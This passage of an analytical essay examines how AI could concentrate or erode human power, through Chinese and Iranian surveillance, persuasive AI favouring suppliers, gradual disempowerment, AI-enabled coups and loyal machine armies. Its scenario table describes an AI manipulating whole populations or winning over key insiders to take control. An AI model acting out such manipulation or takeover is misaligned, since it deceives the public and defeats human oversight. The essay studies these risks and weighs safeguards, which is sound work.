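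China's Covid controls show that a government can restrict people without persuading them, but that public anger can still force it to change policy. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen bank deposits. Anger at the restrictions grew until crowds in several cities protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for censors to detect. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but it detained some protesters and stayed in power.

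Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to extreme violence, not technology. The government used live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

Iran has been presented as evidence of AI's limits, and it is good evidence that cameras could not prevent an uprising. The government still needed thousands of men willing to shoot. Foreign fighters are useful for this because they have no relatives in the crowd, and armed machines would have none either. Today's autocracies are therefore a fair guide to how AI works for surveillance and censorship, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what would happen if it replaced soldiers.

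### Who gains from persuasive AI

A politician in a democracy has to win office before replacing anyone with machines, so persuasion could still help at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran a contest between AI and expert persuaders, write that AI's advantage might give more power to the richest users, among others. Large companies, campaigns and governments already spend heavily on influence, and could use the best AI in place of the professionals they now hire.

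Suppliers could also gain power. Even if everyone had equal access to the same AI, the company that made it could decide which positions it would argue for. An assistant might write superb letters for and against a new airport but only vague ones in favour of breaking up AI companies, which would tilt the debate in the supplier's favour. The changes to Grok's political answers were a clumsy example of an owner's power to do this.

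Hackenburg and colleagues also give reasons to expect the reverse. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with established rivals. The canvassers in their experiments earned £140 an hour, far more than most village campaigns can afford, whereas a chatbot costs almost nothing to run. People might also be better informed if the AI was more accurate than the leaflets and advertisements it replaced.

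The small group probably gains less than this suggests. In the cost estimates for political chatbots, nearly all the money went on getting people to start a conversation, and a village campaign has no more money for that than before. It can argue as well as a supermarket chain but can't reach as many people. Cheap AI would help most where people already come looking for information, such as at a public meeting or on a charity's website. The supplier's advantage is harder for competitors to erode, because the supplier already has both the audience and the system.

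### Losing influence with no one in charge

People could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that societies have served human needs partly because they could not function without people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. As AI becomes cheaper or better than people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human needs, even if no AI seeks power or coordinates with other AIs.

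In the economy, firms replace first employees and then managers with AI, because otherwise they will lose to competitors that do. The state then collects its taxes from AI companies instead of workers. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its schools without going bankrupt, and one that lives on AI revenue could do the same. In culture, AI produces most of the stories, arguments and companionship. A movement that persuaded its members to stop working or having children used to weaken itself, but such a movement might flourish if machines did the work and the recruiting.

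Each change makes the others more likely. People who have lost their economic importance have less influence over laws, and weaker laws let companies replace more people. In a culture full of friendly AI characters, people may also come to see handing over decisions to AI as normal. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be irreversible and count it as an existential catastrophe. People's beliefs would be influenced a great deal along the way, but nobody would have planned the outcome or set out to manipulate them.

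Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, is not convinced. In rough notes published as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the plausible versions either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those people intended, or end with a few people in power. His main economic point is that people could lose their wages without losing their income. If AI did all the work and people owned all the AI, people would still receive everything the economy produced. A nurse with no savings might get none of it, but a shareholder would be richer than ever, so power would become concentrated without shareholders losing any.

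He applies similar reasoning to the state. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies are few enough to negotiate, and would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. He guesses that developers solving the technical problem of alignment and everyone still losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also suggests that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, while a coup may not.

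The time available to respond may be less useful than it appears. If activity that AI systems carry out for nobody's benefit started at 1 per cent of an economy and grew by 15 per cent a year while everything else grew by 5 per cent, it would still make up only about 6 per cent after 20 years. Many people would then think the warnings had been exaggerated. After 50 years it would make up nearly half. Davidson describes a world in which owners come to accept this waste, prefer AI that does not mention it, and look down on anyone who complains. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

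The main disagreement is over whether formal ownership would protect people. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. Shareholders and presidents might one day command AI systems only in name, too. Although the monarchy shows how power can become ceremonial, it is a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne in another struggle with Parliament.

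In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as protest, regulation and organised resistance. People react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, just as depositors can empty a healthy bank after a rumour that it will fail. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval well before the technology arrives.

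This is a strong objection to the idea that a society would drift into helplessness without a fight, but it gives less reason to expect that people would win. Strikes and protests work mainly because governments and employers need the people who take part, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade. Dock workers can strike effectively against automation while the port still depends on them, but a strike ten years later, after the port has automated, would be nearly useless. If Jedlička is right that the conflict will come early, people would still have much of their bargaining power.

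### Who would hold the goal

The scenarios differ most in whose purpose the AI would serve:

| Scenario | Who holds the goal | Persuasion needed | Unity needed among AI systems | Most important safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic manipulator | An AI | Lasting influence over much of the population | Very high, across millions of conversations | Independent rival assistants, with regular comparison of their answers |
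| Loss of control through key people | An AI | Enough to win over a few insiders | High among the copies involved | Approval by two people for risky changes, and easy reporting |
| AI-enabled coup | A leader or small group | Little, once machines can replace staff | High, but obedience to the leader supplies it | AI that refuses to help seize power, and no single group in control of it |
| Dominance by rich users or suppliers | Companies, parties or governments | A great deal | Moderate, within each campaign | Competition, and openness about what an AI will not argue for |
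| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody | No deliberate campaign | None | Lasting legal and economic power for ordinary people |

Weak persuasion is most reassuring about the first and fourth rows, where the whole plan depends on changing many minds. It is only slightly reassuring about the second, and hardly at all about the third and fifth. Disunity among AI systems offers some protection in the first two rows, but a human leader could impose unity in the third. In the last row, disunity might make matters worse, because competition between many companies and their systems drives people out.

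The amplification claim fits the coup and the dominance of rich users or suppliers, because a person or organisation wants the result in both. It doesn't fit gradual disempowerment, which nobody wants, even though that scenario has no AI manipulator either. So the claim can be true even of a coup that ends a democracy. The AI would only have amplified what one person could do, by supplying obedience that the person could never have obtained by argument.

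Amplification by AI has already played a part in mass killing, and it didn't take an AI with aims of its own. Jones recalls in Scientific American that Facebook used AI to keep people on its platform longer, which helped hateful posts spread. A United Nations report called the platform a "useful instrument" for spreading hate in Myanmar, and the company admitted its role in amplifying the violence there. Soldiers and their supporters did the killing, and nobody has measured how many fewer people would have died without the posts.

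Human dictatorships have not been permanent. Some fell when soldiers changed sides, as Romania's did in 1989, and others became less repressive after the ruler died and his followers quarrelled over what to do next. A ruler with a loyal machine army would no longer have to fear soldiers changing sides, and could leave instructions for the machines to keep obeying after his death.
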